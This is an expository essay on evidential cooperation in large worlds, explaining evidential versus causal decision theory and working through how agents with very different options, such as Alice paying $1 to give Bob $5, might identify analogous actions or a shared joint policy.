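# Evidential cooperation between agents with very different options, and how to identify analogous actions

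## How a choice can be evidence about a distant agent's choice

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Its proponents hold that an agent can have a reason to help strangers in distant parts of the universe, with whom it will never interact, because its decision to help is evidence that others who reason similarly are helping it. The idea is fairly simple when everyone faces the same choice. It gets much harder when they face different choices, for instance when one party is a young civilisation with few means and the other is an AI system that controls a world. Most of the methods used in the harder case come from the simpler one.

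### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Alice and Bob each choose, once, whether to pay $1 so that the other receives $3. They cannot talk, neither sees the other's choice before making their own, and each cares only about their own money.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice pays | Alice +$2, Bob +$2 | Alice −$1, Bob +$3 |
| Alice refuses | Alice +$3, Bob −$1 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

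Whatever Bob does, Alice ends up $1 richer if she refuses, and Bob can reason the same way about her. So both refuse and get nothing, although each would have had $2 if both had paid. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard game-theoretic advice is to refuse.

Now suppose that Bob is a near-copy of Alice. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes near-copies as agents who differ only in ways that don't affect their reasoning. For example, one may have forgotten a childhood memory, be better at basketball, or read the rules in a different font. Alice can't be certain that Bob will do what she does, but she would be surprised if he didn't. Two theories of rational choice differ on whether that should matter to her.

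Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, so if she follows CDT, she uses the same probability r that Bob will pay when evaluating both of her options. Paying is then worth 3r − 1 dollars and refusing is worth 3r, so refusing is better by a dollar whatever the value of r.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Let p be Alice's probability that Bob pays given that she pays, and q her probability that he pays given that she refuses. Paying is worth 3p − 1 to her and refusing is worth 3q, so she should pay whenever 3(p − q) is more than 1. If Bob is a near-copy of Alice, p is much higher than q, so she pays.

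Only the difference p − q matters to the decision. This difference is Alice's acausal influence on Bob: how much her taking an action raises, by her own beliefs, the probability that he takes the analogous action, without any causal effect. In symbols,

c_AB = P(B takes the analogous action | A acts) − P(B takes the analogous action | A does not act).

In the dollar game, the analogous action is paying. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), an essay on agents who face very different decisions, works through this game with an influence of 0.5 in each direction. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 more than refusing, for both Alice and Bob. The break-even influence is one third, and with an exact copy, where the influence is 1, the gain is $2. Only the size of the rise in the probability that the other player pays matters, so a rise from zero to 50% counts the same as one from 40% to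 90%. Alice can therefore have reason to pay even if she is pessimistic about Bob paying.

The influence, c_AB, measures how much Alice would learn about Bob by finding out what she does. It describes her beliefs rather than a frequency. Oesterheld remarks that if two near-copies played this game repeatedly and made the same choice every time, a statistician would find no correlation in the results, because nothing in them varies. Bob's corresponding number, c_BA, need not equal Alice's, since he may have different information.

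This kind of argument is older than ECL. Davis made a version of it in 1977 and Horgan another in 1981. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter named it superrationality, the idea that equally rational players of a symmetric game should choose as if all will choose alike. He tried a game of this kind on friends and colleagues. In Oesterheld's simplified version, 20 people receive a letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, while answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each person gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C. Someone who is alone in answering D gets $43, and someone who is alone in answering C gets nothing.

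Hofstadter thought "choice" was slightly the wrong word for what his players were doing. Schoolchildren work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and if reasoning leads one rational player to C, it will lead the others there as well. This argument relies on perfect correlation and requires an assurance that every player is rational. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision-making, which comes in degrees. Even weak influence on each player can justify cooperating if there are enough players. A participant who answers C gives up $5 and gains $2 for each additional cooperator, so her answer must be evidence for at least 2.5 additional cooperators, which is an influence of about 13 percentage points on each of the 19 others. With a single opponent, the same stakes could never justify cooperating, since she would give up $5 to gain at most $2.

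### Similar reasoning and prediction

Even when two agents don't think alike, their choices can correlate because somebody has predicted one of them. In Newcomb's problem, a highly reliable predictor sets out a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it holds $1,000,000, but only because the predictor modelled the player beforehand and acted on the result. Some proposals for cooperation at a distance work similarly. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes what is usually called acausal trade, in which the parties simulate one another to reach an agreement. Each can then make its help conditional on what it finds in the simulation.

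ECL doesn't require agents to simulate each other. Under the no-prediction assumption, no agent observes or predicts another's choice, so similarity of reasoning is the only source of correlation. Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated because they think in similar ways about similar questions, even though neither models the other in particular.

The no-prediction assumption matters because it rules out good information about the other players, which can destroy the evidence on which the argument depends. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal clerk who has become nearly perfect at guessing the answers of local players. A player in the 20-person game is about to mail a postcard with C written on it when the clerk tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs. The expected number of cooperators is about the same whether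 she sends C or D, so under EDT she should switch to D and keep the $5. She then learns that the clerk had told all the others the same sort of thing, and that they had switched for the same reason. Each of them would still have done better by defecting if he had told everyone that the others were cooperating. Oesterheld proposes that agents decide as they would have committed themselves to decide before the clerk spoke.

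Causal decision theorists object that Alice should refuse because her choice has no effect on Bob's. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, state the argument for Newcomb's problem. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way one causes a better result by taking both boxes. In the dollar game, Bob will pay or he won't, and refusing leaves Alice a dollar richer in either case. Paying would give her good news about Bob but no extra money. Evidentialists begin their reply with exact copies. If Bob runs the same deterministic reasoning on the same inputs, one of them cannot pay while the other refuses. Alice will therefore never be in a situation where Bob pays and she refuses, so her choice is between $2 and nothing. The causal calculation evaluates paying using a probability that Bob pays which Alice would abandon as soon as she learned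 that she had paid. If Bob is only a near-copy, the two could choose differently but probably won't, and evidentialists see no point between copy and near-copy at which the evidence should stop counting.

I would be wrong to call this settled, and philosophers have not settled it.

In a survey Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers took both boxes and about 20% took one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

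A different worry is that anyone who acts on correlations will act on silly ones. Oesterheld discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum, but chewing gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. One should clearly chew gum, but doing so seems to be evidence that one has the gene, so EDT seems to forbid it.

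Oesterheld gives two answers. First, the correlation in the gum case comes from a common cause, a gene that influences the decision, whereas the correlation between Alice and Bob is closer to a logical one, since the same reasoning gives the same result wherever it runs. Second, EDT may permit chewing after all. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it, so if someone instead decides by reading the study and calculating, her decision may be little evidence about her genes.

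If someone performs an act only for reason X, the act is no evidence about what people who don't know or care about X will do. So there is little use in cooperating on superrational grounds with players who don't take superrationality seriously. The same point blocks an obvious attempt to cheat. Suppose a player named Dennis adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no interest in Dennis's name, so his reasoning only makes it more likely that another player, Dana, is adopting a rule with an exception for Dana.

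One can reach much the same verdicts without EDT by using functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An agent following this theory asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that every instance of the procedure returns the same output. Two copies cooperate because they run the same procedure. Treutlein lists this theory, together with EDT and some variants of CDT, among those that favour cooperating with an identical agent. It is less clear how far the theory extends to agents whose procedures are merely similar, because it has no agreed formal statement. EDT is the convenient choice for calculations with c_AB because it uses conditional probabilities, which come in degrees.

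### From two players to a large universe

On Earth the argument rarely has much force, because people usually know a good deal about how others behave, and their own choices add little evidence to that. Oesterheld combined superrationality with the idea that the universe contains a great many agents about whom we know almost nothing. He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality. The present name came later, according to CLR's *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on the subject.

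The combination needs two premises. The first is that the universe is very large and contains many similar agents. Treutlein argues that there is probably a vast or infinite universe with enormous numbers of civilisations in parts that cannot affect one another, and that some agents there are likely to be so similar to humans that human actions are evidence about theirs. He and Oesterheld both use "multiverse" broadly enough to include ordinary space that extends far enough, so neither needs anything more exotic.

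The number of agents matters for the same reason as in the 20-person game. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest only 1% more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, we should expect ten million additional cooperators. He denies that this is a bet on a tiny probability. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent chance of one in a thousand of being blue, one can be confident that the box holds quite a few blue balls. But the comparison works only if the influences on different agents are independent. If the small probability were instead the chance that this reasoning applies to distant agents at all, it would apply to all of them or none, and acting on it would be a bet on a small probability.

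Agents who all want the same things have no reason to trade with each other, so the argument also requires similar reasoning in agents with different values. Oesterheld expects this similarity because a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and is compatible with almost any goals. For example, a sadist and a philanthropist could both use EDT. Researchers disagree about how strongly the choices of agents with different values correlate. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values.

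The second premise concerns universe-wide values, which are values about what happens anywhere, including places the agent can never causally affect. An agent who wants less suffering wherever it occurs gains from a friendly act in another galaxy, while an agent who wants only its own comfort does not. Oesterheld sees humans as a mixed case, since most people in rich countries would pull a drowning child out of a nearby pond, but they give rather little to charity and prefer local causes when they do.

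Both premises hold in his main illustration. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where hardly any is left. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy societies. A distant agent cares about art and interesting things. Her world is full of them, but also of misery that she has ignored and could easily relieve. If each agent promotes what the other values, both do far better than if each makes a small further gain by its own standards.

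Oesterheld also works out a general version for agents who are perfectly correlated and face identical choices. Each of n agents can either produce b_u units of value for itself or give b_other units to each of k others picked at random. If one gives, all give, and each act of giving reaches any particular agent with probability k/n. An agent can therefore expect n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other if all give, compared with b_u if all produce value for themselves, so it should give whenever k × b_other is larger than b_u. With k = 1, an agent should help another's values whenever it can do so more efficiently than it can help its own, which means its own values get no priority. This result depends on assumptions that Oesterheld himself calls unrealistic, including exact symmetry.

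### When the options differ

In the games so far, everyone has had the same options, so Alice could ask what her paying indicated about Bob's paying without having to explain how the two actions were related.

In another of Finnveden's games, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount he likes to Alice. The influence is still 0.5 each way. None of Bob's options is labelled "cooperate", so it is unclear which transfer becomes more likely if Alice pays. If the analogous action is to give up the same sum, Bob would send $1, and Alice can expect to lose 50 cents (0.5 × $1 − $1). If it is to confer the same benefit, he would send $5, and he can expect to lose $2.50 (0.5 × $5 − $5). Neither interpretation gives both of them a reason to take part.

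Oesterheld described the same difficulty in 2017, writing that in such cases it is "unclear what our decisions correlate with", even for agents who know that their decision algorithms are very similar or identical. Finnveden proposes looking for the match at a more abstract level, in how the agents choose a joint policy, which assigns one recommended action to each of them. Until such a level is found, c_AB has no definite value in a game like this one, because it is defined in terms of an analogous action and Bob has a range of actions that could count as analogous.

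## What counts as the analogous action when the options differ

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send her any amount. Neither literal reading of "Bob does the same" gives both of them an expected gain. The table shows each player's expected gain if each has an influence of 0.5 on the other.

| Bob "does the same" by | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
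| giving up the same sum ($1) | 0.5 × $1 − $1 = −$0.50 | 0.5 × $5 − $1 = $1.50 |
| conferring the same benefit ($5) | 0.5 × $5 − $1 = $1.50 | 0.5 × $5 − $5 = −$2.50 |

Alice can't count on the $1.50 in her column. She gets it only if her paying makes it 50 percentage points more likely that Bob sends $5. If Bob reasons at all like her, he will notice that sending $5 is a bad deal for him and won't do it. So 0.5 is not a plausible influence for that pair of acts, however alike the two are. The same goes for Bob's $1.50 in the row above, since Alice has no reason to pay for a 50-point rise in the chance of getting a dollar back.

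If the influence of 0.5 held for a deal between them, any transfer between $2 and $2.50 would be worth it to both. But sending $2.30 doesn't look like "the same act" as paying $1 under any ordinary description, and Alice would have to work out the range before she thought of sending that amount.

### What evidential decision theory needs

Strictly, EDT has no use for the phrase "analogous action". It needs a probability for each thing Bob might do, given each thing Alice might do. If T is the amount Bob sends, Alice should pay when

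E[T | Alice pays] − E[T | Alice refuses] > $1.

Suppose she thinks that if she pays, there is a 30% chance that Bob sends $2.40, a 20% chance that he sends $1, a 10% chance that he sends $5, and otherwise he sends nothing. His expected transfer is $1.42. If she refuses, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that he sends $1, so his expected transfer is $0.10. The difference is $1.32, so she should pay, and she can work this out without deciding which of the three transfers is analogous to paying.

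Bob has the harder problem because he has more options. He should send the amount t that maximises 5 × P(Alice pays | Bob sends t) − t, so he needs to estimate that probability for every t. Suppose it is 10% for any amount under $2.20 and 60% for $2.20 or more. Sending nothing is then worth 50 cents to him and sending $2.20 is worth 80 cents, so he sends $2.20. If the jump came at $3 instead, he would send nothing. Calling some amount "the analogous action" is a guess about where the probability jumps, and anyone who could estimate the probabilities another way wouldn't need the phrase.

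Oesterheld considers it infeasible to calculate directly how agents' decisions correlate when payoffs are asymmetric, and he suspects that no simple rule describes these correlations across different agents and situations. He compares the problem to a well-known and unresolved one in Kant's ethics, which is how to identify the maxim (roughly, the general rule) that an act falls under. But he thinks an act may have no single correct maxim, whereas the correlations follow from a correct account of decision-making and of how to form beliefs, so one can be right or wrong about them.

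He also points out that people make such matches all the time. Anna hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. Later, another friend hurts his left arm. We expect him to bandage that arm and the doctor to come to him; we don't expect him to bandage his right arm, or Anna's. His act differs from Anna's in most of its physical details, but we match the two easily because we know that Anna acted to stop the bleeding.

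The choice of description matters more in a theory based on whether two agents run the same algorithm. In functional decision theory, Alice chooses one output for every instance of her procedure, which is clear enough when Bob faces the same choice. In the dollar game, though, the two instances receive different inputs, so even if Alice and Bob run identical code, it can return "pay" for her problem and any amount at all for his without contradiction. Alice first has to find a question that they are both answering, such as whether to take part in a fair deal, and treat the answer as the shared output. If she chooses a bad description, she is wrong about what she is deciding, whereas an evidentialist who does so only gets a bad estimate of some probabilities.

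### Acts, rules of thumb and procedures

A puzzle adapted from Hofstadter, which Oesterheld calls Platonia five, shows how much can depend on whether choices match in the action itself or in the probability of taking it. Twenty people get the same letter. If exactly five of them reply, those five receive a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody receives anything. If all twenty reply or all twenty stay silent, nobody wins. They can do better by each replying with the same probability. The best probability is 1/4, which gives about a 20% chance that exactly five reply.

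Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone decides, before looking, to reply only if their number is between 1 and 5, they are certain to succeed. Five people then act differently from the other fifteen, although all twenty follow the same rule. But they must choose that rule without talking. Exact copies could pick any five numbers and trust the others to pick the same ones. People who aren't exact copies need a set that stands out, and 1 to 5 stands out more than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12.

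Lukas Gloor discusses which differences between two agents' situations matter in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017; "MSR" abbreviates ECL's old name). Suppose two agents each decide whether to press a button. The buttons can be different colours without this mattering, provided neither agent cares about colour. It probably doesn't matter either if one agent's reward is apples and the other's is money, as long as they care equally about their rewards. It certainly matters if pressing the button would benefit one agent and harm the other. Differences in stakes may matter too, since an agent with an enormous amount to win might be more anxious to avoid a mistake.

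By this standard, Alice and Bob are in quite different situations. She has a yes-or-no choice to turn $1 into $5 for him, while he chooses from a range of amounts and can only move money one for one. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor argues that whether two such situations are similar depends on how abstractly the agents view them. Agents who do quite different things in practice may still share the general problem of choosing a rule that would produce large gains if everyone followed it.

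The concrete act is the lowest level. Matching at this level specifies exactly what each agent should do, but it only works between agents with nearly the same options. Both failed matchings above applied it to agents whose options differed too much.

At a more abstract level, the agents share a rule of thumb, which Gloor calls a cooperation heuristic. Finnveden gives the example of being more inclined to help the values of agents one plausibly correlates with. It is fairly clear what following that rule would mean for an agent with different options or values. Gloor describes how agents with value systems A, B, C and D might all work on one priority they share, while those with E, F, G and H work on another. The two groups would act differently but follow the same rule about convergent interests.

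This gain in similarity comes with some loss of precision. Gloor's example of a heuristic is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when doing so requires little sacrifice, and to avoid hurting them for small gains. He admits that this is very vague and that, if everyone followed it, the gains would be far from the maximum.

The heuristic fails in the dollar game. Alice can give Bob $5 for $1, which is clearly a large benefit at low cost, so under the heuristic she pays. Bob can't give Alice a dollar without losing a dollar, so he keeps his money, and Alice is certain to end up $1 poorer. In a large universe this need not be a problem, because a third party may be well placed to help her values, and ECL doesn't require the agents she helps to be the ones who help in return. But the dollar game has only two players. Finnveden's looser rule gives Bob a reason to send something, but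 he could satisfy it by sending a cent.

An agent may also be following a different heuristic from the one it thinks it is following. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing". He imagines a value system, Straightforwardism, whose priorities most other cooperators share. Its proponents decide that a crude version of the compromise is good enough, and they expect others to be equally relaxed. But they were content with a crude version because it suited them. Proponents of an unpopular value system, Complicatedism, have no such reason, so the Straightforwardists' choice is little evidence about theirs. The Complicatedists can make the same kind of mistake if they take extra care of small and neglected value systems and expect others to do likewise, when they only thought of doing so because their own value system is small and neglected.

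The highest level is the choice of a decision procedure. Finnveden reads "action" broadly enough to include "decide what to do using algorithm Y". In his proposal, Alice and Bob both choose whether to follow a procedure that looks for a joint policy under which everyone expects to do better than by naive optimisation. Naive optimisation means pursuing one's own values without regard to acausal reasons to cooperate. The influence of 0.5 in the dollar game is at this level. If Alice follows the procedure instead of refusing to pay, she thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too instead of sending nothing.

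The two choices are similar because the argument for following the procedure doesn't depend on anything specific to Alice. She and Bob each depart from their own values only where they expect to gain by it. But the procedure gives no definite instruction until someone has carried it out, and no real agent could do that exactly. Finnveden wonders whether one agent's good-faith approximation is evidence that others use much more advanced versions. He also asks what happens if more sophisticated agents would, on reflection, change the procedure a lot. If Alice's rough version and Bob's polished one have little in common, her using hers may be weak evidence that he uses his.

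### Adopting a common standard

Oesterheld had already tried to solve the problem at a high level of abstraction in 2017. His example has three players who reason very similarly, care only about how much cake they eat, and cannot talk to each other. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. If each player counts a cake of the flavour they like less as one unit (either flavour, for player 3), they start with 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld suggests redistributing the cakes so that player 1 has two vanilla and one strawberry, player 2 has one strawberry, and player 3 has two vanilla. Their totals are then 5, 4 and 2.

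Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off than at the start. For example, if players 1 and 3 then swap a strawberry cake for a vanilla one, player 1 gets 6 and nobody loses. So if player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, it is hard to say whether he should expect vanilla in return, or how much. The degree of difficulty depends on the game, and Oesterheld thinks the right decision may still be obvious when one player gains only slightly more than the others from cooperating.

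His proposal is that all the players adopt the same compromise utility function,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is player i's own utility function and λᵢ is the weight it receives. Each player then does their own part of whatever plan maximises u*. The weighted sum is less arbitrary than it looks. By a version of a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the compromise must have this form if it never ranks one prospect below another that no player prefers. Adopting u* is now the analogous action. Since the function depends less on the details of any one player's situation, it is easier to judge what adopting it indicates about the others.

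This can also give more definite guidance than a heuristic. If an agent's utility is the sum of the value it places on what happens in each part of the universe, as for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, then others can help it without knowing what anyone else is doing. Some values don't add up in this way. An agent who only wants the Riemann hypothesis settled somewhere gains nothing from a helper who repeats work done elsewhere.

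Choosing the weights is the difficult part. One could rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and add them up. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire would then spend half her resources on a beggar's goals and get little back, so she has no reason to accept the rule. The beggar might adopt it in the hope that she does too, but if he does so because it favours him, his choice is poor evidence about what people who know it would harm them will choose. The Straightforwardists made the same mistake. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but he leaves open exactly how to measure that gain.

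Even well-chosen weights may not determine an act. With three cake eaters and two flavours, maximising u* gives all the strawberry to one player and all the vanilla to one player, so at least one player gets no cake. The exception is when two players' weighted utilities tie, because u* is then the same for any division of the cake between them.

The same problem arises in the dollar game. With equal weights, Alice should pay, because Bob gains $5 and she loses $1. But every dollar Bob sends adds as much to her utility as it takes from his, so u* has the same value whatever amount he sends. If Alice's weight is slightly higher than Bob's, he should send everything he has, and if it is slightly lower, he should send nothing. No choice of weights makes an amount between $2 and $2.50 uniquely optimal.

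Sometimes agents can restore symmetry by deciding earlier. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each receive two buttons that control a cake machine, and each can press only one. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and on the first day neither knows which flavour the machine makes. If they decide then, their positions mirror each other, and they can in effect agree that all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more.

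If the two flavours are equally likely, each agent can expect 2.2 units of utility under the agreement, compared with 1.5 if both press for themselves, for every unit of cake an agent would get by pressing for itself. On the second day they learn that the machine makes vanilla, and agent 1 now does worse under the agreement than without it. Their original choices to commit matched, but their choices may stop matching if agent 1 reconsiders.

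Gloor doubts that people can use this trick for ECL. Most of them already have some idea whether their values would benefit, and someone who commits because she expects hers to benefit cannot expect people who doubt that theirs would to commit too.

### Drawing the group too narrowly or too widely

A proposed match also determines who counts as a fellow cooperator. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines a mystical brand X that compels its bearers to cooperate with any other bearer of X. They need not cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if Y is otherwise identical to X.

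Ordinary agents can end up in the same position without such brands. Suppose Alice will cooperate with anyone whose procedure gives both sides equal expected gains, and Bob with anyone whose procedure gives both sides equal returns on what they put in. Both are sincere cooperators, willing to give something up. But if Alice describes her choice as following her particular rule, that description excludes Bob, and her paying is evidence only about other people who divide gains as she does. The description "pay $1 to give $5" is even narrower, since it covers only people with Alice's options.

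If she widens the description to "be helpful", the group includes nearly everyone, even people who would send only a cent and people who have never heard of superrationality. Her paying is then weak evidence about what the average member will do.

Instead of a brand, Armstrong uses what he calls a linking, which is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "We will decide alike." A linking is self-confirming if both agents' believing it would make it true. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who both believe they will decide alike will both cooperate, so their belief is true. If they both believe they will decide in opposite ways, each will defect in the hope that the other cooperates, so they will decide alike and their belief will be false.

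Armstrong shows that such a linking can hold for some decisions in a range and fail for the rest. A coupon pays £1 if a coin landed tails. One agent is offered the coupon if the coin landed heads, and two agents are offered it if the coin landed tails. None of them knows how the coin landed, and all give their winnings to the same cause. Buying is good for the cause at any price below two thirds of a pound. In a variant, each agent has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5 pence, perhaps because of its colour.

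"We will decide alike" is still self-confirming at prices below two thirds of a pound or more than 5 pence above that. Between those prices it isn't, because an agent who likes the colour of Gloor's buttons might buy while one who doesn't would refuse. So such a trivial difference matters only where it could change the decision. An agent can also accept several linkings with different partners. Armstrong remarks that a common ancestor of all the agents would want them to take every cooperation brand they could get.

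He doesn't claim to have solved the asymmetric case. When agents differ, they can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so their cooperation becomes a negotiation. He assumes they have some agreed method for dividing the gains and doesn't take the problem further.

### Two answers from game theory

Game theorists face the same problem in games that don't involve distant civilisations. In Hofstadter's method, players compare only the outcomes where they all make the same choice, and pick the best one. But in asymmetric games, two actions can share a name and have consequences that the players value very differently, which is largely why *Superrational types* (2018) deals only with symmetric games.

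Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, drops the requirement that the players do the same thing. He keeps the idea that neither player's choice can change while the other's stays fixed, by assuming that, whatever happened, both players would be rational and would correctly anticipate each other. His method is to cross out every outcome that gives some player less than they could guarantee themselves, and to repeat this on the remaining outcomes until at most one is left. If one is left, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and in symmetric games it matches Hofstadter's answer. The method doesn't allow players to randomise or to be indifferent between two outcomes.

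It gives a definite answer in the dollar game if we limit Bob to sending $0, $1.50, $2.40 or $4.50. Each player can guarantee breaking even, so we first cross out every outcome in which either does worse. That leaves four outcomes: Alice refuses and Bob sends nothing, or Alice pays and Bob sends one of the other three amounts. In these outcomes Alice pays whenever Bob sends money, so in the second round Bob can guarantee himself $3.50 by sending $1.50. Crossing out every outcome that gives him less leaves only the one in which Alice pays and Bob sends $1.50.

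With a finer menu, he would send barely more than a dollar. This approach needs no notion of "the same act", but it gives Bob nearly all of the gain only because he has more options. The answer also depends on perfect anticipation. With an influence of 0.5, a promise of $1.50 is worth 75 cents to Alice, and she would refuse.

The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium keeps the notion of doing the same, but applies it to changes in what people do. In the multiplicative version, as *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) states it, a set of contributions x* is an equilibrium if, for every player i,

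Uᵢ(x*) ≥ Uᵢ(a·x*) for all a ≥ 0.

The condition is that no one would prefer everyone to scale their contribution up or down by the same factor. In an additive version, no one would prefer everyone to raise or lower their contribution by the same amount.

These two tests differ even in the dollar game. Suppose Alice may pay any part of her dollar, with Bob receiving five times as much. Her paying the whole dollar passes the multiplicative test when combined with a transfer from Bob of $1 to $5, and passes the additive test when combined with any transfer. Lowering both payments by the same sum makes no difference to Alice and costs Bob money, so even a transfer of $10 passes the additive test, although it leaves Bob $5 poorer than if neither had done anything.

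Describing the options differently can also change the result, even if the test stays the same. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, consider two countries that reduce emissions. Country i achieves a reduction qᵢ by spending Cᵢ = kᵢ(e^qᵢ − 1), with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, so country 1 can do it more cheaply. Each country's payoff is the total reduction minus its own spending. The countries might ask whether they would like everyone to scale up their reductions, or their spending. Since each level of spending corresponds to exactly one reduction, both questions are about the same options. The last row of the table applies the additive test to this example, where the test requires kᵢe^qᵢ = 2 for each country.

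| What "the same" means | Country 1's reduction | Country 2's reduction | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing; each country acts alone | 1.609 | 0.693 | 1.503 | 1.803 |
| Same factor on physical reductions | 2.154 | 1.560 | 2.190 | 1.834 |
| Same factor on spending | 2.231 | 1.464 | 2.033 | 2.033 |
| Same amount added to physical reductions | 2.303 | 1.386 | 1.889 | 2.189 |

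Both countries are better off under any of the three versions than if each acted alone. But country 1 does best under the first and country 2 under the last, so they have selfish reasons to favour different readings of "doing our part".

Sloev and Lianos also explain why symmetric examples hide the problem. In the condition for an equilibrium, the effect of each player's contribution is weighted by its size qⱼ. If we describe contributions on a new scale z = f(q), the weight becomes proportional to f(qⱼ)/f′(qⱼ) instead. When all the players are identical and contribute equally, this changes every term by the same factor, so the condition stays the same. The scale on which players count as "doing the same" therefore makes no difference in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma and matters only when their situations differ.

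The economist Itai Sher raised this difficulty in 2020. Sloev and Lianos report that Sher argued the theory needs a morally privileged way of measuring what people do. By their account, Roemer accepted that the result depends on the description, but replied that finding the relevant symmetry in a situation is part of what cooperation requires. The baseline matters as well as the scale. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), whether Kantian players can avoid exploitation by self-interested players depends on the point from which the Kantian players measure contributions.

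Roemer's reply is reasonable for a theory of how people ought to cooperate, but it helps an evidentialist less. Alice wants to know what Bob is likely to do, and a symmetry she finds morally attractive is relevant only if it plays some part in his reasoning.

### Checking a proposed match

These failures suggest some questions for Alice to ask before she relies on a match. The most important is whether the same reasons would lead to both acts. In another of Oesterheld's games, people stand in a line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. If they don't know their positions, "give to the next person" is a good match, and everyone has reason to give. If they do know their positions, the person at the front has no reason to give, because nobody can give to her. The second person can work this out, so he has no reason either, and so on down the line. Knowing their positions changes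 people's reasons for giving without changing the description of the act.

Alice should also check whether Bob would accept his part. "Confer the same benefit" fails this check because Bob would lose $2.50. The $10 transfer that passes the additive test also fails. A description under which Bob's act resembles Alice's isn't enough if he has a plain reason not to do it.

Finally, the match should hold under any equivalent description of the options. Alice's probability that Bob sends $2.30 can't depend on whether she thinks of his action as sending $2.30 or as keeping everything except $2.30. If a match holds under one description and fails under an equivalent one, the similarity was probably only in the wording. The exception is when the agents themselves think in terms of one description. For example, if both countries plan their climate policy as a share of the budget, that measure is part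 of how they reason, and either may use it to predict the other.

Following a common procedure does better on these questions than any direct match between paying $1 and sending some amount. Alice and Bob can have the same reason for following it, it is worth following only if both expect to gain, and it doesn't depend on whether they count what they give or what they keep. But the procedure is useful only if they can both work out, without talking, how much Bob should send.

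## Building a joint policy and choosing its terms

Finnveden's procedure tells an agent to consider everyone else who is trying to decide what to do and to search for a joint policy that meets three conditions:

1. The agent expects its own values to do better if it follows the procedure, and the procedure outputs this policy, than if it optimises naively.
2. Every other participant expects the same for its own values, judging by its own beliefs.
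3. The policy is easy to coordinate on. It should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one participant without being worse for another, and it should divide the gains fairly. It should also either stand out as the natural choice or still work if other agents, approximating the procedure in their own ways, find slightly different policies.

The first two conditions require Alice to estimate her influence on Bob, meaning how much more likely he is to follow something like the procedure if she does. She also has to estimate how much influence Bob thinks he has on her. If all the influences are zero, everyone who follows the procedure pursues their own values, so an agent who expects to have no influence gives up nothing by adopting it.

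The procedure is a way of choosing a policy, such as "Alice pays $1 and Bob sends $2.33". Alice and Bob can both apply it to the same description of the whole game, including both players' options, and get the same policy. They act differently only when each carries out their own part. This avoids the earlier problem of two identical programs receiving different inputs. It also explains how Alice's paying can be evidence that Bob sends $2.33, although the two acts have little in common. Her paying indicates that she followed the procedure, which makes it more likely that he also followed it and so sends that amount.

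As with the $5 transfer, Alice can't attach this influence to a policy that is bad for Bob, because the procedure never outputs one.

This reasoning is somewhat circular, because what Alice should expect from Bob depends on what he works out, which depends on what he expects from her. Treutlein doubts that an agent can first form beliefs and then choose, because working out the conditional probabilities already involves making choices. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem with his own scepticism that ECL has practical implications for humans.

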